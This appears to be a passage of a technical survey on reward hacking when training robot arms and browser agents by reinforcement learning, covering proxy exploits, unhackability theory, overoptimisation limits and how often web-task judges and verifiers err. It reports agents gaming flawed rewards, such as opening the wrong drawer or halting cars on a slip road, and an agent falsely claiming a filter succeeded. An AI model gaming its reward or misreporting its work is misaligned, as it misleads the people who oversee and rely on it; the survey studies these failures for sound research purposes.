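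The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the nine cases come from only two tasks and several share a starting policy. The check also works only for failures that someone has already labeled. An engineer who sorts attempts only into successes and failures will not find that one kind of failure scores well, and the check cannot detect a trick that the policy first discovers during training.

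### Changing what the reward model sees

In the drawer task, training more cautiously only slowed the problem that the check predicted, because wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. Luo and colleagues also considered subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction, but this made matters worse because Robometer scored middle-drawer attempts higher under the wrong instruction.

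The solution was to edit the images. After each attempt, a program loads the simulator's saved states, moves every object not named in the instruction back to where it started, and renders the camera images again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the arm opened the upper drawer, that drawer appears untouched in the new images, and the attempt earns no credit for opening it.

On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, while the average score of successes barely fell. Training with the edited images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training with the true completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%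 of attempts. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

The method needs a simulator that can move individual objects after the fact, so it can't score practice on a physical robot. It also assumes that the instruction names every object the robot has to move. If a robot has to push a box aside to reach a cup, but the instruction mentions only the cup, the edited images would show the box back in the way.

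Editing the images also hides damage. If the arm knocks over a vase, the edited images used to compute the reward still show it standing. The method removes the reward for moving the wrong object but doesn't penalize it. Across all attempts, successful or not, the share in which the arm pulled out the upper drawer still rose by 4.7 percentage points, about the same as with the completion signal.

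A stricter rule gave no reward if any object not named in the task moved more than a millimetre. In 85 of its 88 successes, the starting policy had nudged another drawer by at least that much, so the rule took away nearly all the rewards for success. Training with it reduced the number of successes to 25 out of 512.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

The drawer experiment concerns one kind of mistake in two reward models. The theory of unhackable proxies by Skalse and colleagues is more general, and its answer depends on which policies are being compared. Two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. The drawer's numbers supply an example:

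| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure | Average Robometer score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 30% | 10% | 60% | .36 |
| B | 25% | 30% | 45% | .42 |

B scores higher than A but succeeds less often, so an algorithm that moves from A to B improves the proxy score and makes the robot worse at its task.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, including the set of all policies. Containing an open set means that the set has at least one policy whose action probabilities can be changed in any sufficiently small way without leaving the set. On such a set, if the two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same return, they rank the policies identically.

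A policy's return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action in each situation multiplied by how often the policy takes it there (with later visits discounted). If two rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other. An open set of policies leaves room for that change, because a policy in it can be altered slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Considering only nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this, because they also contain an open set.

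An imperfect proxy can still be unhackable when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Suppose a cleaning robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since no combination scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

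Skalse and colleagues' second theorem states that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is another reward that is unhackable with it, does not rank the policies identically and does not treat them all as equal. They required only that at least two of the policies differ in how often they take some action in some situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) showed that the theorem needs a slightly stronger condition, which is that the points do not all lie on one line when each policy's set of these frequencies is plotted as a point.

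The same paper proved a related result for simulators. A simulator is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. One example is the simulator in which a pot slid too far when hit, so the robot learned to hit it. If every policy is allowed, including those that change their behaviour over time, any simulator that ranks policies differently from the real world is exploitable, unless all policies perform equally well in the simulator or in the real world. Unlike with rewards, restricting the policies to a finite list does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect simulator exists.

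Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only error is to undervalue some brilliant policy that the agent may never find. A dishwashing robot, for example, is unlikely to discover a solution to climate change while it learns.

#### Low error does not guarantee a good policy

A reward model with a small average error may still be unsafe to train on. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) showed that low prediction error does not guarantee low *regret* after optimisation. Regret is the difference between the true return of the best possible policy and that of the policy that training produces.

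For example, suppose a test set has 1,000 attempts, 10 of which open the wrong drawer. A reward model scores the other 990 correctly but gives those 10 a 1 instead of a 0, so its average error is only 0.01. Yet a policy that opens the wrong drawer every time earns the maximum reward and never succeeds, so its regret is as large as it can be. The average error was small because wrong-drawer attempts were rare in the test set, but training on this reward can make them common.

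Accuracy is still useful, since more accurate judges generally trained better policies in Lee and colleagues' tests. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model will train a good policy.

### How much optimisation is too much?

If a proxy goes wrong only when the policy moves too far, engineers could stop before that point. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where that point lies for language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the "gold" score instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised answers for the proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

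The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. When the system generated n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the gold score followed the curve

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where a and b depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(a − b log d). Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores.

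A KL penalty did not raise the gold score for a given distance from the starting policy. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. Stopping at the peak also requires a trusted score to locate it. Even with such a score, stopping at the peak would not have been enough in the main drawer runs, because the success rate was still rising while wrong-drawer failures grew.

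Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. They assume that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that each answer's quality is independent of the others'. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, then the gain in true reward is at most

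$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise this ceiling. More comparisons raise it only slowly. Even if every answer is relevant, so that p = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data's part of the ceiling from about 3.9σ to 5.4σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted growth with the logarithm of M fitted the results closely. All of those experiments used language models.

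The size of the largest errors also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme overestimates are too common. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light-tailed errors. Robometer's score can't exceed 1, which rules out unlimited overestimates, but a moderate error across a whole category of attempts was enough to cause the trouble with the drawer.

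Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, optimising the proxy with a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty has to be. They recommend penalising changes in the situations the policy reaches as well as in the actions it takes. A small change in action can lead to a very different situation, as when a robot changes direction slightly early in an attempt and its hand reaches a different drawer. They measure these changes with the χ² divergence, which did better than the usual KL penalty in their tests.

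The result of the drawer experiment is compatible with this guarantee. If the true reward is just the success rate, Robometer did improve it. The guarantee applies to opening the wrong drawer only if the true reward penalizes that and the proxy correlates with this fuller reward.

#### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulations, covering traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. For five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of these cases it fell suddenly, when agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

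In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys for everyone, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge with little disruption, but those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress on their journeys.

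More capability was not always harmful. In one version of the video game, agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true measure was the game's score. Larger agents flew better and did well on both. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion. This may differ from the traffic simulation because extra capability there made a new exploit possible. A larger network could find the trick of stopping, whereas both language models may already have been able to write whatever the proxy overrated.

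### Which assumptions hold for robots and web agents?

Skalse and colleagues' theorems assume a finite number of situations and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. A physical arm moves through a continuous space, and many judges score a whole video or browsing session, so the theorems don't apply directly. Their practical warning still does. Finding two policies that a proxy ranks in the wrong order, as with A and B above, is enough to show that the proxy is hackable.

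The reweighting rule assumes a fixed reward, a penalty for moving away from the starting policy (a KL penalty), and training that reaches the best policy under that penalty. The reward is usually fixed, since most teams freeze the judge during training, but the penalty is often missing. Yang and colleagues trained their browser agent without one, and PPO usually limits only how far each update moves the policy, so many small updates can still take it far from where it started. Training also usually stops before it reaches the best policy. The rule is therefore better at predicting which behaviours will become more common than at predicting how much more common they will become.

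It is most useful when the starting policy already produces the behaviour in question. A robot that has learned from demonstrations and practises one short task often meets this condition. A robot that starts from random movements is less likely to meet it, as is a web agent that practises on thousands of different sites and may find new ways to satisfy the checker.

Web agents often receive a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of an attempt. The rule then multiplies the probability of every accepted attempt by the same factor, whether the agent did the task or only fooled the checker. Suppose an agent does the task in 20% of attempts, fools the checker in another 5% and earns nothing in the rest. With β = 0.5, the rule changes these shares to 57%, 14% and 29%. Real successes still outnumber false ones by four to one, but false successes are now almost three times as common as before. If one of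 the two is easier for the network to learn, the ratio will also shift, and the recorded reward will not show in which direction.

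## How are agents that operate websites trained by reward?

Browser agents can be trained with the same algorithms as robot arms, without wearing out any motors. But engineers don't control most websites the way they control a robot's workspace. The companies that own the sites redesign them without notice, try to block automated visitors, and fulfil any orders an agent places. Much of the effort in training browser agents therefore goes into providing environments where they can practise.

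### What the agent sees and what it can do

Some agents read a page as text, which can be HTML (the code from which the browser builds the page) or an accessibility tree (a shorter outline of the page's buttons, links and text). *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained agents on HTML that often ran to thousands of tokens per page (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads). To save memory, its software replaced each earlier page with a short placeholder but kept the full list of actions.

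Other agents look at screenshots of the page. They click by giving pixel coordinates or by naming the number that software has drawn on a button. All these agents have much the same basic actions: click, type, scroll, go back, and finish with an answer.

A screenshot often doesn't show whether an action worked. A click may have missed its button, or the page may already have been at the bottom when the agent tried to scroll. Yang and colleagues had the browser compare the page before and after each action and report the result in words, for example that a field now contains "New York, NY" instead of what the agent typed. Training without these messages lowered success by 5 to 8 percentage points on all three of their benchmarks. Adding the previous screenshot brought no consistent benefit and increased training time from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours. In *OpAgent*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026)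 also show their agent only the latest screenshot, because they found that current models tend to hallucinate when given several in a row.

### Why live websites are hard to practise on

A shop's home page may show different products on every visit, so the same clicks can lead to different pages. This is a problem for GRPO, which compares several attempts at one task as if they had all taken place under the same conditions. If only one attempt runs into a pop-up, its score partly reflects bad luck.

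Many sites also block automated visitors. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by their trained agent and traced 51 to blocked access or other trouble with the site or browser. Faulty reasoning or losing track of a requirement caused 27, misreading the page or clicking in the wrong place caused 13, and badly defined tasks or problems with the judge caused 9.

If training counted a blocked attempt as a failure, it would make sensible actions less likely. Yang and colleagues' software therefore records why each attempt ended and can exclude those that ended for technical reasons. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) list the sites that refuse access and stop using them. Guo and colleagues discard attempts that end at a login page or a lost connection. These exclusions make the rewards less noisy, but the agent then practises mostly on sites that allow it access.

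Some actions can't be undone. In *DynaWeb*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent practising on live sites may accidentally buy things, change accounts or submit data. Even on a private copy of a site, one action can interfere with the next task. In an example from Wei and colleagues, an agent logs out as instructed, then is told to edit the user's profile, which it can no longer reach. If it trains only on recordings of an earlier version of itself that never logged out, it won't learn that it has to log in again. According to *WEBSERV* (2025), the set-up in *WebAgent-R1* also let several agents use the same server at once, so they could interfere with each other and make training unstable.

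Practice in a browser is also slow. In a simple set-up, many browser sessions run together, and all of them wait for the slowest page to load before taking the next step. On 64 processors, Bai and colleagues needed 264 minutes to collect 1,800 attempts this way, but 49 minutes when each session continued without waiting for the others.

### From toy pages to copies of real websites

Early projects avoided most of these problems by building their own pages. *World of Bits* (2017) is best known for tiny artificial pages that gave an agent tasks such as clicking a named button or filling in a short form. *WebShop* (2022) simulated a shop with more than a million real products. The agent had to buy an item that met a written request, and a program scored the purchase by how well its type, features and price matched.

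WebArena, released in 2023, came closer to the real web. Researchers run it on their own servers, and it consists of working copies of a discussion forum, a shop, the shop's management pages, a map and the code-hosting site GitLab. Each of its 812 tasks comes with a *verifier*, a program that uses fixed rules to check the outcome, for example by checking whether a confirmation message appears. WebArena-Lite is a subset of 165 tasks that people have checked.

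Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this environment in *WebRL* to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. Its success rate on WebArena-Lite rose from 4.8% to 20.6% after it imitated demonstrations, and to 42.4% after training by reward. GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, had a success rate of 17.6% without special training. A larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters rose from 12.7% to 23.0% after imitation and to 49.1% after training by reward.

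The agents trained only by imitation often got stuck repeating an action, such as scrolling down a table. After practice, the agent was better at recovering. For example, when a map search for "Pharmacy near CMU within a 20-minute walking distance" found nothing useful, it tried "Pharmacy near CMU" instead.

Qi and colleagues wanted far more practice tasks than WebArena supplied, but the new tasks had no verifiers. So they trained a judge that reads the instruction, the list of actions and the final page, then answers yes or no to whether the agent completed the task. Wei and colleagues didn't need a judge because they used 647 WebArena tasks that already had verifiers. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO, and it reached a success rate of 44.8%.

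The difference between 42.4% and 44.8% is only four tasks out of 165. The two papers also report different scores for the untrained model, which got 8.5% in Wei and colleagues' comparison. So the results don't show that either source of reward trains better agents. Verifiers are simpler and cheaper to run, but somebody has to write one for every task, and outsiders can't inspect the database behind a company's live website.

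### WebGym: practice on thousands of live sites

Bai and colleagues pooled ten existing collections of web tasks and expanded them into 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 sites, although 20 sites account for about half of the tasks. GPT-4o wrote a list of requirements for each task, and the agent earns a reward only if a judge finds that it met all of them.

One task is to find an upcoming piano concert by a prizewinner of the Chopin Competition. Its nine requirements fall into three groups, which cover whether the concert qualifies, who the pianist is, and when and where the concert takes place. GPT-4o can turn this task into five easier ones, with three to seven requirements each, by leaving out one or two groups at a time. An agent that can't yet do the whole task can then earn a reward on an easier version, and nobody has to score its individual steps.

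The training method was very simple. The agent attempted tasks, and the algorithm trained it to imitate its successful attempts and did not use the failed ones. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different site that never appeared in training. GPT-4o scored 27.1% on the same test.

### OpenWebRL: fewer tasks, chosen carefully

Yang and colleagues also trained agents on live sites, but they used about 2,200 of WebGym's tasks, less than 1%. They removed the easier versions of tasks, tasks that overlapped with their benchmarks, tasks on obscure or unstable sites, and near-duplicates.

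For the demonstrations, they used a less strict filter and had a model with 235 billion parameters attempt each task four times. GPT-4.1 judged the results. They kept only the shortest successful attempt at each task and limited the number of tasks per site, which left 412 demonstrations on 70 sites. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to imitate these, then trained it further with GRPO. Each round used 48 tasks with five attempts each, and the system replaced any group whose five attempts all earned the same reward. The main training run collected about 54,000 attempts.

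The table shows success rates on three benchmarks that use live websites. WebVoyager covers popular sites, Online-Mind2Web has longer tasks on 136 sites, and DeepShop has shopping tasks with several conditions.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| After imitation | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| After practice for reward | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
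| The large model that gave the demonstrations | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% |

The small model ended up outperforming the model it had imitated, which is almost 60 times its size. Starting instead with an 8-billion-parameter model raised the average across the three benchmarks only from 68.4% to 68.7%.

#### What the reward costs

Yang and colleagues' reward relies on GPT-4.1 as a judge. If an attempt follows the required format and ends with a final answer, GPT-4.1 judges whether it succeeded, based on the task, the answer, a record of every action and three recent screenshots.

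One training run needs about 43,200 of these verdicts, which cost about $545, or just over a cent each. To avoid this expense, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts that GPT-4.1 had marked. The judge's verdicts matched GPT-4.1's on 89.8% of 500 new attempts.

An agent trained with the cheaper judge averaged 68.3%, almost the same as with GPT-4.1. Its success rate was about five points lower on WebVoyager and about five points higher on DeepShop, though DeepShop has only 150 tasks, so the difference there is about seven tasks. The 89.8% measures agreement with GPT-4.1, which also makes mistakes.

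#### What made a difference

Yang and colleagues limited each practice attempt to 15 steps for 90 rounds, then to 30 steps for another 50. They compared this with using one limit throughout.

| Limit during practice | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 steps | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| 15 steps | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| 30 steps | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% |
| 15 steps, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |

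Ten steps are too few for many tasks on the two harder benchmarks, and an attempt that runs out of steps gets no reward, even if it was going well. Starting with 30 steps did worst on WebVoyager. The gains from combining 15 and 30 steps are small on the other two benchmarks, and some of them may come from the extra rounds of training.

The algorithm can also learn from each batch of attempts more than once. Two passes worked better than one. With three passes, the training reward stayed high, but success on the benchmark peaked early and then fell, so someone watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

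Yang and colleagues also tried imitating only the successful attempts. Success on Online-Mind2Web fell below 30% during training, while with GRPO it rose above 50%. (These figures are lower than those in the table because they come from tests without the paid browser service used for the official scores, which gets past many blocks.) A similar method improved Bai and colleagues' agent, perhaps because they had many more tasks or because they removed useless steps from the successful attempts before imitating them.

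As the agent trained with GRPO, the average number of steps it needed fell from 14.0 to 8.9. The share of steps in which it discussed being blocked rose from 14% to 24%, and it more often summarised what it had already tried.

When Yang and colleagues gave the trained agent four attempts at each task, at least one attempt succeeded on more than 90% of the tasks. The agent can evidently do many tasks that it doesn't do reliably. Repeated attempts are useful for looking something up, if there is a way to pick out the right answer, but repeated attempts at ordering a dishwasher part might place duplicate orders.

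### Practising on stored or imagined pages

Live sites change between attempts, and WebArena covers only a few kinds of site. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide training sites that are both stable and varied. It stores the responses that real sites send to the browser and replays them later, so the sites stay the same between attempts but an agent can still interact with them. It also uses language models to build new sites based on real ones. An agent trained on thousands of these environments outperformed open models of similar size on several benchmarks.

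Ding and colleagues let the agent practise without any website, so it places no real orders with shops during practice. They trained a large language model on recordings of real browsing to predict how a page changes after an action. The agent chooses an action, the model describes the resulting page, and this repeats for up to five steps. A model then judges whether the simulated attempt completed the task.

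On WebArena, the agent's success rate rose from 15.8% after imitation to 31.0%. An agent that Ding and colleagues trained with the WebRL method reached 26.7%. When they replaced the trained page-predicting model with the general language model it was built from, the agent reached only 20.9%. These results aren't comparable with the 42.4% above, which comes from WebArena-Lite.

The agent did worse after practicing only on imagined pages than it did after imitation. The good results came when real demonstrations made up half of the training attempts. These demonstrations came from the collection the agent had already imitated, so new demonstrations can't explain the gain.

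The page-predicting model matched the true description 97% of the time when an action changed only part of a page. About 36% of actions in the test data led to a new page, and the model got about 12% of those pages completely wrong, which is about 4% of all steps. If the errors are independent, about 20% of five-step attempts contain a completely wrong page, as do about 44% of attempts with 13 steps, the average length in one of Bai and colleagues' speed tests. Ding and colleagues found that imagined attempts of four or five steps worked best.

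To cover the later stages of long tasks, they started many imagined attempts partway through a real recording, much as Popov and colleagues started their robot arm close to a finished stack of bricks.

Errors in the imagined pages can also make the reward wrong. If the model wrongly predicts an order confirmation after a click on the wrong button, the judge may count the attempt as a success. A page-predicting model also can't supply a shop's current prices, so it is better for teaching an agent to search and fill in forms than for teaching it facts about a site.

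### Rewarding the steps in between

A reward at the end of a task doesn't identify which of 20 clicks was the mistake. Researchers have tried to solve this by choosing easier tasks, penalising useless steps and rewarding progress.

#### New tasks from failures

Qi and colleagues adjusted the tasks to the agent's ability. After each phase of training, a language model wrote new tasks based on those the agent had failed. A value network estimated the agent's chance of success at each new task, and the system kept tasks where that chance was between 0.05 and 0.75. This removed most tasks that were too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. A person also removed tasks that were clearly unreasonable or impossible.

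This approach adds no bonuses that an agent could collect without finishing a task. Its main weakness is that the trained judge has to score tasks that have no verifier. The value network might also underestimate the agent and so throw out useful tasks.

New tasks can make the agent forget what it learned from old ones. Qi and colleagues guarded against this with a KL penalty and replays of earlier successes. Without the replays, performance got worse over time. Their agent did much better than the 30.3% reached by one trained with DigiRL, an earlier method that uses a fixed set of tasks. But DigiRL also updates the agent differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new tasks contributed.

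#### Penalties for useless steps

A click that leaves the screen unchanged probably achieved nothing. Bai and colleagues removed such steps from successful attempts before training their agent to imitate those attempts, which let it learn from fewer of them.

Guo and colleagues subtract a small amount, such as 0.001, from the reward when an action fails or has no visible effect. They subtract nothing if the action leads to a new address or lands on a working button or link. If neither happens but the screen changes, another model judges whether the change was useful.

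The highest score for a step is 0, so the agent can't collect reward by repeating the same steps. But the rule penalizes only actions that do nothing, so the agent can click the wrong link without penalty as long as the link works. The rule therefore discourages ineffective actions more than it guides the agent towards its goal.

Guo and colleagues tested their agent on tasks from 87 live sites that it had not practised on. Its average score rose from 2.01 to 3.56 out of 5. However, the judge that gave these scores also supplied most of the reward during training, so some of the rise may come from the agent learning what that judge scores highly.

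#### Milestones

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) reward progress more directly in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They found that untrained agents and agents trained only by imitation failed most often by getting stuck partway, in 42% to 49% of failures. In their method, the model Gemini 2.5 Pro splits each task into milestones and checks when the agent reaches them. For example, to copy a code project from GitLab, the agent has to find the project, open the menu for copying it and choose the right option.

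A network learns to predict progress from these checks. Suppose a successful attempt has three milestones, takes nine steps and reaches the first two milestones after steps 2 and 4. The network learns to predict 1/3 at step 2, 2/3 at step 4 and 1 at step 9, with evenly spaced values in between. At step 7, three-fifths of the way from step 4 to step 9, the target is

$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.87$$

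During practice, the agent earns an extra reward when its predicted progress rises.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the milestones track success. Of the attempts that reached every milestone, 79% succeeded. But 40% of successful attempts missed at least one milestone, and a reward that required all of them would have penalized those attempts. The number of milestones reached was better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC of 0.84.

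With this method, Gemma 3 12B, another open model, improved from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite. The paper gives WebRL's score as 38.4%, or about eight fewer tasks out of 165.

Because the extra reward depends on changes in predicted progress, opening a menu and closing it again should earn little overall. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't meet the strict conditions under which potential-based bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. Elsewhere, they say that milestones are guaranteed not to bias the agent against the real goal, but their method doesn't support that guarantee. The network also learns to predict progress only from successful attempts. Robot judges trained that way ranked failures poorly, which may matter here because a browser agent fails often during training.

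#### Judging every step

*Web-Shepherd* (2025), by Chae and colleagues, is a reward model that scores an agent's individual steps. According to Wang and colleagues, it turns a task into a checklist and tracks the agent's progress through it. If a user wants a particular dishwasher part, the checklist might include finding the right model, opening the page for the part and adding it to the basket. The reward model can then detect a mistake before the agent reaches the checkout.

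Wang and colleagues warn that learned step-level rewards take a lot of computation to run and are vulnerable to over-optimisation, particularly when there are few correct labels for intermediate steps. A model that scores 20 steps per attempt gives the agent 20 chances to exploit a mistake, compared with one when only the outcome is scored. Wang and colleagues present their milestones as more reliable because each is either reached or not, though a language model still decides whether the agent has reached a milestone, and a learned network turns the answers into a reward.

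Yang and colleagues' agent improved a lot without any reward for progress, so step-level rewards seem most useful for tasks so long that the agent almost never finishes them.

### How do trained agents compare with the leading models?

Yang and colleagues compared their small agent with proprietary systems that had not trained on their tasks. The table gives success rates and the number of steps each system could take.

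| System | Steps | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenWebRL, 4 billion parameters | 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 90.6% | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| Gemini computer-use preview | 100 | 88.6% | 57.3% | 62.0% |
| OpenAI computer-use preview | 100 | 70.9% | 58.3% | 24.7% |

The small agent did best on the two harder benchmarks, even with fewer steps. But the scores for the proprietary systems come from earlier papers, and the websites may have changed since. The comparison shows that training by reward can bring a very small model up to the level of much larger ones from 2025, but it doesn't show how the small model would compare with the leading models of late 2026.

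Scores also depend on the software around the model. In January 2026, Guo and colleagues took first place on WebArena's leaderboard with 71.6%. Their system has four modules, which plan the work, locate buttons, check each result and write the answer. Gemini 3 Pro runs all of them except the one that locates buttons. The system also uses tips that people wrote for each website.

Guo and colleagues trained a single model by reward, without this team of modules, and raised its score from 27.4% to 38.1%. But for the 38.1% figure, a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, and the model had practised on the benchmark's own test tasks, though without seeing the answers.

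## How far can the checks on a web task be trusted?

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to order the cheapest drain hose that fits their dishwasher. A verifier could search the shop's database for an order with the right part number, or compare the agent's final message with a stored answer. A judge would instead read the record of the attempt. Both the verifier and the judge can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one.

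| Check | A failure it could accept | A success it could reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | the order contains the right hose, but also a warranty the user never asked for | the agent ordered an identical hose that the shop lists under another part number |
| Judge | the hose is still in the basket, but the closing message reports an order | the order went through, but the confirmation page isn't among the screenshots the judge received |

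A verifier can miss anything its author didn't anticipate, and a judge can miss anything the record doesn't show.

### How both compare with experts

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, measured how often each kind of check is wrong. They collected 1,302 attempts by agents built on four language models. The tasks came from five benchmarks and ranged from shopping to office software. Six experts on web agents judged whether the agent in each attempt succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. A second expert relabelled one agent's attempts on WebArena, and the two labels for success agreed 89.3% of the time.

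Lù and colleagues then compared 12 judges and the benchmarks' rule-based verifiers with the expert labels. *Precision* is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and *recall* is the share of real successes that the check accepted.

| Check | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based verifiers | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Judge with the highest precision (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% |
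| Judge with the highest recall (Qwen2.5-VL) | 64.3% | 89.8% |

Even with the best judge, three in ten accepted attempts were failures. In one case, much like the hose left in the basket, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another case, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted this claim.

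The verifiers were right more often when they accepted an attempt, but they rejected 44% of the real successes. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, but the verifier accepted only the park's name, so it rejected the answer.

These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts found that GPT-4o succeeded in 42.3% of attempts and Qwen2.5-VL in 33.3%. The verifiers put these rates at 25.6% and 29.5%, and a GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, so both automatic checks wrongly ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher.

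The expert labels are open to dispute too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, reviewed 30 attempts that the experts had marked as successes and considered 8 of them failures.

Verifiers can be less brittle than the one that rejected Acadia. In *OpenComputer* (2026), which covers desktop software, the verifier inspects the state of the application after the attempt. It matched people's verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a judge that used the same checklist. The judge saw only part of a terminal window, for example, and had to guess the rest. But outsiders can't run this kind of check on a company's live website.

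### What does 88% agreement mean?

Projects that train on a judge's verdicts usually report how often the judge agrees with people. Kar and colleagues, who trained on stored and synthetic websites, report 88% agreement for their GPT-4o judge. Two experts agreed with each other about as often, but how good 88% is depends on how many attempts succeed.

If 10 out of 100 attempts succeed, a judge that rejects everything agrees with people 90% of the time. A judge with 88% agreement makes 12 mistakes, and its precision is highest if all 12 are failures that it accepts. It then accepts 22 attempts, of which 10 are real successes, so its precision is at most 45%. If 50 of the 100 attempts succeed, a judge that makes 12 mistakes has a precision of at least 81%. Kar and colleagues' starting model could already do 57% of their held-out synthetic tasks, so their training was probably closer to the second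 case.

A more useful figure is the *false-positive rate*, the share of failed attempts that the judge accepts. If a share s of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share t of the successes and a share f of the failures, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,t}{s\,t+(1-s)\,f}$$

Rosset and colleagues measured t and f for three judges on 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks. At least two people labelled each attempt. The last two columns show the formula's results for their figures.

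| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes accepted | Precision if 10% succeed | Precision if 50% succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager's judge, with GPT-4o | 60% | 88% | 14% | 59% |
| WebJudge, with o4-mini | 40% | 88% | 20% | 69% |
| Universal Verifier, with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 69% | 49% | 90% |

The Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues' own system, is a judge. It writes a list of criteria before it sees the attempt, picks out the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and checks the agent's claims against them. But if only a tenth of attempts succeed, a false-positive rate of 8% would make about half of its acceptances wrong. On a second set of 140 attempts, its false-positive rate was 1%, which would make 88% of its acceptances correct at the same success rate.

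Older judge designs accept fewer failed attempts when they run on a newer model, but they still accept many. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge accepted 28% of failed attempts instead of 60%, though it also rejected slightly more successful ones.

Benchmark scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5's success rate on WebVoyager is 90.6% with the benchmark's own judge and 71.0% with the Universal Verifier. The 71.0% figure may be too low, since the Universal Verifier rejected almost a third of the real successes in the table above.

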